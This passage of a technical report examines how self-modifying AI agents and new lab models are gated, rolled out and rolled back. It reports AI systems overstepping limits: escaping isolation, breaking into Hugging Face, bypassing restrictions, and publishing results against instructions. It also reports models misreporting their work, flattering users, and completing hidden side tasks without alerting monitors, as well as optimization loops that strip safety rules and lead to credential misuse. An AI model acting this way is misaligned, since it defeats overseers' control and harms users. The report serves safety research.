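| 32 points | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

These loops used 40 tasks per decision. When the protection lowered task success by 15 points, all six harnesses kept it in loops with only 20 tasks and lost it in loops with 40. The difference comes from the exact paired test, which needs at least five gains to accept a deletion that only turns failures into successes. If each task has a 15% chance of a gain, the deletion reaches five gains 17% of the time with 20 tasks and 74% of the time with 40.

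The contrast was sharper than expected. A simulation that So and colleagues had fixed in advance predicted that about two in six of the 20-task loops would lose protection. With 120 tasks per decision, loops lost protection in five of six runs even when the safeguard lowered scores by only 3 points. That result is less certain because the larger sets repeated tasks from a pool of 60, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances in the 120-task loops.

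A larger selection set is still better for detecting real improvements. But if a gate scores only success, any safeguard that slows the agent down counts as a defect, and a more accurate gate will more reliably accept updates that remove it.

The language model that freely rewrote harnesses relaxed checks but seldom deleted a whole safeguard, even when asked to make the harness cheaper. One edit told the agent to check the account only if a note's owner was unclear. When that was the only safeguard, the misuse rate was 63%, compared with 38% for the original wording on the same tasks. Of ten edits to safety text that the gates accepted, seven relaxed a check, and the ten raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points.

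### What a harm audit misses

An obvious response is to test each candidate for harm before accepting it. For example, So and colleagues tried a gate that ran each candidate 120 times on trap tasks and rejected it if it caused new harm or exceeded the 5% limit. None of the six AppWorld loops that used the gate lost protection, but five ended with a safety margin of 1.

The audit missed the lost redundancy in AppWorld because the candidates were safe under the model that ran the test. Its size alone does not explain the miss. In a version of the operations service where each danger had exactly one safeguard, the same audit kept every safeguard and rejected all 23 harmful deletions that a greedy gate had accepted.

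Losing redundant safeguards matters when something else changes, such as the model. In one loop, the gate rejected any update that caused new harm on the trap tasks in its selection set, but it accepted three deletions that left matching as the only safeguard. The final harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek but in 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, which was almost as often as with no safeguards. The original harness misused no credentials in 80 runs with Qwen3-30B.

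Matching is enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depends mainly on owner labels, perhaps because the labels don't require it to look anything up. Under Qwen3-30B, harnesses that kept owner labels and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, compared with 9 of 40 for those with owner labels alone and 89 of 200 for those without owner labels. The rules had seemed interchangeable during the loop, but they weren't for another model.

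Few developers would make this switch, because Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the same harness misused credentials in at most 5% of runs. The danger therefore seems greatest when a developer sends some tasks to a much cheaper model. Repeating the harm audit after any change of model is still sensible, because the first audit covered only one combination of harness and model.

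### Two ways to keep the safety margin

One remedy is to make the safety text read-only. In four loops with free rewriting, So and colleagues restored the original safety text in every candidate before testing it. The final agents solved an average of 72.5% of new ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate in the free-rewriting loops. Their misuse rate was zero under DeepSeek and 1.9% under Qwen3-30B. In the three-step operations tasks, freezing only the rule to ask the owner kept all six loops protected. Agents from these loops solved 95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% for greedy loops.

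Freezing works only if the developer knows which text matters, and unfrozen text can still undermine the frozen rules. One loop left the frozen rules alone but added a tip advising against extra account checks. GEPA, the prompt optimizer, also left the credential rules unchanged in the final harnesses of all three runs, but in two of those harnesses it rewrote the notes template as an instruction to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules, but Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one harness and 5 of 40 with the other. These counts are small, and the five cases came from just three tasks.

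The other remedy is to test for redundancy directly. The gate removes the candidate's safeguards one at a time and accepts the candidate only if every reduced version stays protected. This resembles mutation testing, in which software engineers introduce faults into a program to check whether their tests detect them. The results below are for AppWorld, with six loops per gate.

| Gate | Lost protection | Average safety margin | Misuse, Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
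|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy with harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy with removal test | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The paired test looks best here only because these deletions had little effect on success. When safeguards lowered success, as in the three-step operations tasks, four of six loops lost protection under the paired test and none did under the removal test. But the removal test kept three safeguards in place there, and its agents solved only 65% of ordinary tasks, 35 percentage points less than greedy agents.

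The removal test took about 1,200 extra runs across the six AppWorld loops, about as many as the harm audit needed. With 30 runs per reduced version, it still made some mistakes near the 5% limit. It also checks only whether removing a whole safeguard exposes harm, so it can miss gradual weakening. In all three loops with free rewriting, it let the matching rule weaken. A developer who knows which other model may use the harness can run the removal test on that model. When So and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B, the gate accepted no deletions and the final harnesses caused no misuse under either model.

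Both remedies make sense for a harness with a few clearly labelled safety rules, and freezing takes less work to start with. How often they are needed is uncertain. The study by So and colleagues covered two environments with one kind of harm each, and most of its loops proposed deletions far more often than an ordinary optimizer would. In some other environments, strong models avoided the harm without any written safeguard. Of the study's 177 registered predictions, 113 held. Most of the failed predictions behind the main claims were still right about the direction of the effect. Overall, the results are better evidence of how safeguards disappear than of how quickly they do.

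### Repairs that break something else

Updates can also damage ordinary abilities the agent already had. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent writes itself a new rule after a failure. A separate program then replays up to three similar failures and up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions with behaviour worth preserving. It keeps the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measured score in any replayed session falls by that much.

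Over 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. It rejected 383 rules because of their replay results. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure they were written for but damaged a protected case. The gate accepted 420 rules based on replay. If it had checked only whether each rule fixed its original failure, it would also have accepted the 211 harmful ones, which would have made up a third of the resulting 631.

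The true share of damaging rules could be higher or lower. Two protected cases cover very little of what an agent does, so many regressions must have gone unnoticed. But the gate checked several scores in each session and rejected a rule if any one of them fell by 0.05 or more. Agents vary from run to run, so some of the 211 may have been rejected by chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat the replays to check.

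Replay was too expensive for one benchmark, so the gate checked only whether the failure became less common in the next three sessions. It rejected no rules in those four runs.

Rules that passed individually could still do harm as they accumulated. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the self-modifying agent at first outperformed an unmodified copy but ended up performing worse.

| Quarter of the run | Lead over the unmodified agent |
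|---|---|
| First | +1.7 points |
| Second | +0.9 points |
| Third | +0.6 points |
| Fourth | −1.6 points |

Between the first and last quarters, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or they may have taken up too much of the model's attention. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

The system had a second check for this problem, which replayed all its stored cases with the current rules. It missed the decline because the stored cases came only from sessions in which something had gone wrong, and because it looked for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, whereas this decline was small and spread over many tasks. Replaying an old session may also fail to reproduce how the agent now searches a much longer list of rules.

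The decline is weak evidence on its own. Tayebati and colleagues examined five trends, and this one had a p-value of 0.02. Even if none of the five were real, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one p-value that low. Another model on the same benchmark went from 10 rules to 47 and kept its lead. The self-modifying agents scored higher than the unmodified ones in all 16 runs, though only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that kept every rule, so it isn't known how much the gate contributed.

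A developer can look for this kind of decline by occasionally comparing the whole current agent with an old version on fresh tasks. The comparison needs many tasks because the total change here was only about 3 points.

### Safety decline and interacting updates

Safety can decline even when no update touches a safety rule. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that had collected lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With these lessons in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Software repair tasks seldom call for a refusal, so better scores on them would not have revealed the change.

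Shao and colleagues also measured safety every ten steps while two small models trained on self-generated tasks. Safety fell gradually over 200 steps. A gate that compared each step with the one before would have measured only small changes, much as in bio-creep. For this reason, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, recommends tracking an agent's safety across a sequence of updates.

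Two updates that are each safe can also be harmful together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose rules let an authorized group use certain bank accounts. One update to the agent's prompt adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to anything sensitive, but together they let him use the new account.

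One experiment tested whether updates that are each safe alone can cause harm together without an attacker. It combined updates that existing self-improvement methods had written for different parts of an agent's harness, using only pairs in which the original agent was safe and each update alone kept it safe and useful. It then did the same for sets of three, requiring every smaller combination to be safe.

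| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

The rates range from 0.5% to 18%, so they depend heavily on the tasks and on how the researchers chose the combinations. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B. The sets of three are more troubling, because even a gate that tested every pair would have accepted them.

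Testing the whole candidate, including everything it has inherited, can catch such a failure, but only if a task happens to use the relevant parts together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten entries each in memory, prompts and tools, there are 1,300 ways to pick one entry from each of at least two of the three, and one more entry adds another 120.

Zhang and colleagues therefore run part of the check when entries are used. Their system keeps a map of entries that might interact, and a language model helps select which combinations to include. When an agent is about to act on all the entries in a listed combination, a monitor checks the action first. The system reduced the rate of unsafe combinations to at most 1.27% on the three benchmarks while checking only 20 to 34% of actions. The monitor can stop a harmful action that was not foreseeable at the gate, but neither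 check will catch an unsafe combination that is missing from the map.

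## How do staged testing and rollback limit a wrong decision?

Any gate will sometimes accept a bad update, so an acceptance policy also has to limit the damage. Software developers usually do this by releasing in stages. They test the candidate under increasingly realistic conditions, then give it a small share of real work while keeping the old version ready to take over again.

Microsoft's *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (November 2026) uses the example of an agent that issues refunds. When a refund request times out, the agent may resend it without checking whether the first one went through, which could pay the customer twice. Suppose the agent proposes a new instruction for itself to look up the refund's status after a timeout before trying again.

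### Tests before real use

The quickest checks show only whether the candidate can start, load its instructions, log in and reach its tools. A candidate that fails any of these should not go on to the longer tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first ten tasks served a similar purpose.

The candidate then attempts the timed-out refunds that prompted the update, to test whether the new instruction fixes the fault. If the candidate still sends second refunds, the developer should reject it. Passing is weak evidence about other cases because the proposer has already seen these tasks.

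Regression tests cover work that the incumbent already does well. They might show that the candidate now looks up a status before every refund and gives up on new refunds, which have no status yet. A drop in quality beyond a preset limit should block the candidate's release, and so should a single serious error such as a double refund. Microsoft recommends running these tests with simulated tools and a test database that resets between cases. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent sent more than one refund and whether its reply matches the recorded status. A missing test record or score also blocks the release, which protects against updates that lose the records of their failures.

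### The two gates in OpsHarness

OpsHarness applies both kinds of test to an agent that diagnoses faults in large software services. The agent learns from past diagnoses by editing its own notes, rules and tools. As Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, explain, the system applies each edit to a separate copy of the harness, which then has to pass two gates:

- **Inner gate:** on the cases that prompted the edit, accuracy must not fall and the average amount of text the model processes must not rise by more than 5%. At least one of the two must improve.
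- **Outer gate:** on other cases, the same limits apply, but no improvement is necessary.

Before each round of updates, the system draws new cases for the outer gate, spread across fault types and time periods. If the edit passes both gates, the copy replaces the live harness.

Huang and colleagues tested the system with four language models. Each model worked through a series of past incidents divided into 12 periods. The gates rejected 37% of proposals. The average accuracy in the last period was as follows.

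| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both gates | 83% |
| No self-modification | 43% |
| Accepts any edit that helps on the cases that prompted it | 33% |

An agent that tested its edits only on the original cases ended up worse than one that never changed. In one round, after repeated failures on network faults, it told itself to give network anomalies more weight. This helped with those cases, but the agent then blamed the network for processor and memory faults that it had previously diagnosed correctly.

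Huang and colleagues report no repeat runs for this comparison, so the exact differences are uncertain. A cleaner test used later incidents that played no part in the updates. There, the agent with both gates found the cause 59.0% of the time, compared with 41.4% without self-modification, which is a smaller gain.

The outer gate can also leak test cases to the proposer. After a rejection, the proposer receives the failing cases and can revise the edit, for up to three rounds. If those cases came from the outer gate, the revised edit is tested on cases the proposer has already seen. Accepted proposals took 1.7 attempts on average, so retries were common. Drawing new cases for every attempt would prevent this problem but require more testing.

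### Shadow running and gradual release

In shadow running, the candidate receives copies of live requests, including kinds that no prepared test covers. The incumbent handles the requests, while the system blocks or simulates the candidate's actions. This might reveal that the candidate checks a refund's status hundreds of times because one payment company reports it as "unknown" for an hour after a timeout. The developer should stop the trial if the candidate attempts a prohibited action or if reviewers find that its decisions are often worse than the incumbent's.

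Shadow running is less informative for long tasks. If the candidate would ask the customer for a receipt but the incumbent didn't, there is no real reply for the candidate to read, and a simulated one may reveal to the candidate that it is being tested.

A canary release, which gives the new agent to a small share of users, is the first stage with real consequences. It can show how people respond to the agent. For example, customers told that a refund is pending might file a second request. Microsoft recommends sending 5% of new sessions to the candidate, then 25%, alongside matching sessions on the incumbent. Beforehand, the developer sets a minimum number of sessions, an observation period and limits on quality. The developer keeps the share unchanged while refunds are pending, and returns new sessions to the incumbent if quality falls too far or a critical error occurs. Comparing the two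 versions continuously requires an early-stopping test such as PACE.

A wider release exposes the candidate to rarer cases, customers who weren't in the small release, and the effects of scale. A payment service that handles status checks from 5% of sessions might fail at the end of the month when every session makes them. The alarms that could stop the small release should therefore stay on after the candidate reaches everyone.

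*Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, similarly recommends gradual release, with alarms that automatically restore the previous version when quality falls below a threshold. The thresholds should start near the agent's current performance and tighten as its record improves. AWS's *Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises against letting agents modify themselves while in use, because noisy feedback can make them worse and a bad automatic update reaches every copy at once. This advice is reasonable, but AWS and Microsoft both sell tools for following it, and neither supports it with measurements of how many bad updates the stages catch.

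Adding stages also blocks more good updates. If each of six stages wrongly stops 5% of good updates, independently of the others, together they stop 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The potential benefit is larger, since six stages would let through only one in 64 harmful updates if each stage catches half of those the earlier stages missed. Many more would get through if the stages tend to miss the same ones.

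### How long it takes to rule out rare harm

If a small release causes no harm, the harm may just be rare. Suppose the candidate causes a serious failure on each task with probability p, independently of other tasks. The chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that handles 20,000 tasks a day could still average up to 20 serious failures a day.

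At that traffic level, a 1% release handles 200 tasks a day and reaches 3,000 in 15 days. Ruling out rarer failures takes proportionally longer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks without a failure | 1% release | 5% release | 25% release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | 30 days | 6 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 4 years | 300 days | 60 days |

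With a smaller release, fewer tasks go wrong before anyone can respond. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 tasks a day, the candidate causes a failure in 1 task in 1,000, and people need three days to discover this. In that time, a full release causes 60 failures on average, while a 1% release causes 0.6. A smaller release doesn't provide the same evidence with less exposure, because detecting the problem takes the same number of tasks whatever share of traffic the candidate receives.

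If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 4,700 tasks. If the developer repairs the fault, the count has to start again because the repaired agent is a new candidate.

Showing that a candidate is worse than the incumbent takes even more data. Suppose the incumbent fails on 1 task in 1,000 and the candidate fails on 2. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level, each version has to handle about 18,500 tasks, which would take three months in the 1% release.

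### Delayed and concealed harm

The calculation assumes that every failure is visible by the time someone counts. Some take longer to appear, such as a double refund that an accountant finds at the end of the month. Others never come to light. If m is the number of tasks old enough for a failure to have appeared, and q is the share of failures that monitoring catches, the bound becomes approximately

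p ≤ 3/(q × m).

Suppose failures in the 15-day release take ten days to appear and monitoring catches half of them. Only the 1,000 tasks from the first five days are old enough to count, and because monitoring misses half the failures, they are equivalent to 500 fully monitored tasks. The bound is then 3/500, or 6 in 1,000, which is six times the figure that the simple calculation gives for 3,000 tasks.

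A longer release solves delay if the length of the delay is known. Concealment is harder to deal with because q, the probability that the monitors detect a failure, is usually unknown, and the update itself may lower it. If the candidate deletes the records of its failures, q could be close to zero, and extra traffic would add almost no evidence. A developer can estimate q by planting known failures in the records and counting how many the monitors find, but real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

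Some harm doesn't look like a failure even to the person it affects. A user who gets bad advice from a flattering chatbot may rate the answer highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model tried too hard to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

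The update had gone through several stages of review. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and hadn't asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

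The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests also use those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the user test partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded. A larger test would probably have made the result look more convincing without removing this bias. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes to user feedback, memory and training data had each looked beneficial alone, but together may have weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

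The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day, which left little time to learn from the first users. By Sunday, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block a launch over problems with deception, reliability, personality or other behaviour, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned early trials with volunteers in some cases. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

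Letting testers' impressions block a launch will delay some good updates. But their doubts can justify delaying an update even when they don't justify rejecting it. OpenAI could have held the update for a few days while someone worked out what seemed "off" and wrote a test for it.

### The internal pause of 2026

In a later case, limited use revealed problems before a wider release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the long-running model that it stopped using internally. Only a limited group had access, under monitoring, when the model began to take unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not covered. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved.

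OpenAI used the pause to turn the incidents into new tests and to train the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. A new monitor reviews the whole session instead of single actions. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

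The case is good evidence that limited, monitored use can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the new safeguards are sufficient. The replays covered only known kinds of failure, and the model may not have attempted the same actions again. OpenAI also doesn't say how many sessions have taken place since access resumed, so outsiders can't calculate a bound on the remaining failure rate.

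### What rollback can't undo

Rollback changes which version handles future work, but it doesn't reverse what the candidate has already done. In one of OpenAI's incidents, the model published a new training method on a public site although it had been instructed to report the results only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite it, including one by another company's model. The disclosure did little obvious harm, but a leaked password or medical record would be just as hard to recall.

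A rollback may not stop the candidate immediately. In Microsoft's system, sessions that have already started stay on the candidate until they finish or someone stops them. Microsoft recommends giving each transaction an identifier so that the payment system can recognize and ignore duplicates, and reversing any incorrect payments separately.

Rolling back the agent does not remove what the candidate wrote to shared memory. Suppose the refund agent's candidate writes "this payment company never completes refunds after a timeout" in notes that the incumbent also reads. After a rollback, the incumbent still follows the false note. The note can also distort the canary release, because it makes the incumbent worse too and hides the difference between the two versions. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory would remove the note, but also everything useful that either version has learned since.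 It is better to give the candidate its own memory during the release and copy entries across only after acceptance. If that isn't possible, each entry should record which version wrote it and which earlier entries it drew on.

A late rollback is even harder when other updates have followed the bad one. Suppose version 5 is bad but nobody notices until version 8. Returning to version 4 also discards any real improvements in versions 6 to 8. Removing only version 5's change creates an untested agent, and the later changes may depend on the removed one. The gate accepted those later changes because they improved on a faulty incumbent, so their test results may not apply to the repaired agent. If version 5 also produced training data for a later model, its influence may remain in that model's weights even after version 5's code is removed.

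### What has to be versioned

An old prompt file is not enough to restore an old agent. The developer needs a record of everything that affected its behaviour:

- the exact model, including its weights if the developer controls them;
- the instructions, skills, tool descriptions and code;
- the permissions and software settings;
- the memory, with a record of who wrote each entry;
- the formats of any databases and outside services it uses;
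- the tests, scoring code and thresholds behind each acceptance;
- the parent version of each update and the data used to produce it.

The previous agent may depend on things outside the developer's control, and it may no longer work if a provider has withdrawn its model or another team has changed the database. AWS recommends labelling everything from one release with a common identifier and testing rollback before an emergency by triggering one on purpose. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* recommends freezing the version that users receive before creating a candidate, then releasing exactly the version that passed the tests. Otherwise, a small change between testing and release could give users an agent that has not been tested.

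Actions that can't be reversed need a safeguard before they happen. During a small release, the candidate could prepare refunds but wait for a person to approve them, or the payment system could delay them for a day. The developer can lift this restriction for small refunds first, because a mistake there costs little.

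## What do AI laboratories require before using or releasing a new model?

After an AI laboratory trains a new model, people decide whether employees may use it and whether to release it. They make a few large decisions and often change the rules between them, whereas a research loop applies one fixed rule to many small updates.

### How much of the work models already do

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the estimate has the same weakness as other judgements models make about their own work.

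The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. Reviewers who have to approve several times as much code as before either slow the work down or read each change less carefully. Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to have models do some of the review as well.

People still set the research priorities and decide which models to release, so this is not yet an agent updating itself unaided. OpenAI takes the same view of the industry, saying that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. For now, a laboratory's staff and its current models propose a new model together. The current models write code, run tests, grade results and watch the new model for misbehaviour.

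### Capability thresholds

Under a laboratory's safety policy, a model that scores higher on a dangerous capability needs stronger safeguards, whereas a higher score in a research loop counts in the candidate's favour.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development.

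A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One sign of the Critical level is that, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Both definitions concern the speed of research, so a model could reach either level without choosing its own updates.

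These thresholds may soon change. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or crossing levels that mostly date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic relies more on an overall judgement. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk and considers safeguards as well as models. The report rates the risk of sabotage by a model as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months.

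| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **What it assesses** | Sabotage by models, automated research, known and novel chemical or biological weapons | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement, alignment |
| **Standard** | An overall risk judgement in words | High and Critical levels, each with required safeguards |
| **Who decides** | For the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, research leadership reviewed one recommendation | Leadership decides on an advisory group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process |
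| **Gate on internal use** | A 24-hour alignment review, introduced with Mythos Preview | A safety review before the model leaves the research stage |
| **After a failure** | No unconditional promise to pause development | The model doesn't advance, and OpenAI may pause training or internal use |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and calls for a safety review before the external launch of a model that reaches one. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also calls for a review before large-scale internal use.

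Laboratories have become less willing to promise in advance that they will halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped its version of this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Whether Anthropic rejects a model under its present policy therefore depends partly on that lead, a factor with no counterpart in a research loop.

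### The day before internal use

Employees usually get a new model before customers do. Anthropic used to allow internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. For Mythos Preview, whose capabilities had improved sharply, Anthropic added a 24-hour review. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and it could not act as an agent in internal tools such as the coding assistant Claude Code.

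Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They:

- probed the model's behaviour in simulated situations, with and without suppressing its awareness of being tested;
- tested how well it could evade safeguards, and whether it was hiding dangerous abilities;
- measured how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning;
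- replayed a week of real requests from employees to coding agents;
- reviewed its recent behaviour in training;
- tried to make it steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The model refused to help with either theft, and the reviewers found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals. But they found it better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team recommended going ahead, and research leadership reviewed the findings before lifting the restriction.

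The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which was discovered only during monitored internal use. Anthropic says the tests did not put enough pressure on the model in long tasks, partly because its automated tester has trouble faking very long sessions convincingly. Restricting access also made the review less informative, since a small group's requests are less varied than a whole company's.

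Later monitoring suggests another reason, which is that random sampling of ordinary requests can easily miss rare misbehaviour. The model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions, so testers would need a random sample of at least 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one case. Clearly dishonest behaviour, such as planting a flaw in software and then reporting it as a discovery, occurred in fewer than 2 completions per million and only in earlier versions. Testers would need at least 1.5 million completions for the same chance of seeing it.

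Testers can do better than random sampling by recreating the conditions that provoke a failure. Mythos Preview most often tried to bypass restrictions when it lacked a permission it needed or when a fault blocked its work. But testers did not know to focus on those conditions until the model had been in use.

Anthropic considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it with more tests inside the tools that employees use. The review is probably most useful for stopping a model with an obvious and serious problem. The riskiest version of a model may be one that customers never see. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions.

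### Models that only employees use

Anthropic says its February report considers all of its models, including those it runs only internally. Its policy, however, requires a report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The report's analysis of sabotage focuses on Claude Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable deployed model. Employees gained access to the first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic published its risk assessment of the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

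Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the model it assesses is used heavily within the company for coding, generating data and other work, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could take most of the harmful actions considered in the risk analysis, such as tampering with safety research or corrupting the training data of later models. Anthropic also admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It says these errors posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same standard would not be good enough for a much more capable one.

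OpenAI's written commitments on internal use have also been partial. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released to the public, but covers internal models only "in some cases", when the risk is that they might evade oversight. Critics think these priorities should be reversed for the most capable systems. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares an internal failure to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight, a comparison that fits the attack on Hugging Face.

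OpenAI's rules have since become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the live internet and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for real work, it needs wider access, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

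The monitoring lets OpenAI reverse a decision to proceed at any time. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at each step, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A greedy gate would let the work continue despite the unresolved doubt. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

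To test the system, OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack. The new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weak evidence that the monitors would catch other attacks, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in this one when it improved them.

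A better test came on 20 September, when isolation failed and a model in training reached the internet through a badly configured network service. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

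### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. Eleven days later, many Astra projects were still on hold. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments because it needed that work to decide what to do with the model.

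In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities.

OpenAI accepted a combination of a model and a set of restrictions. The same weights could be unacceptable without the restrictions, so the decision depended on evidence that the restrictions work. If someone found a reliable way around the refusals, OpenAI would have to reconsider the release even though the model had not changed.

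### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

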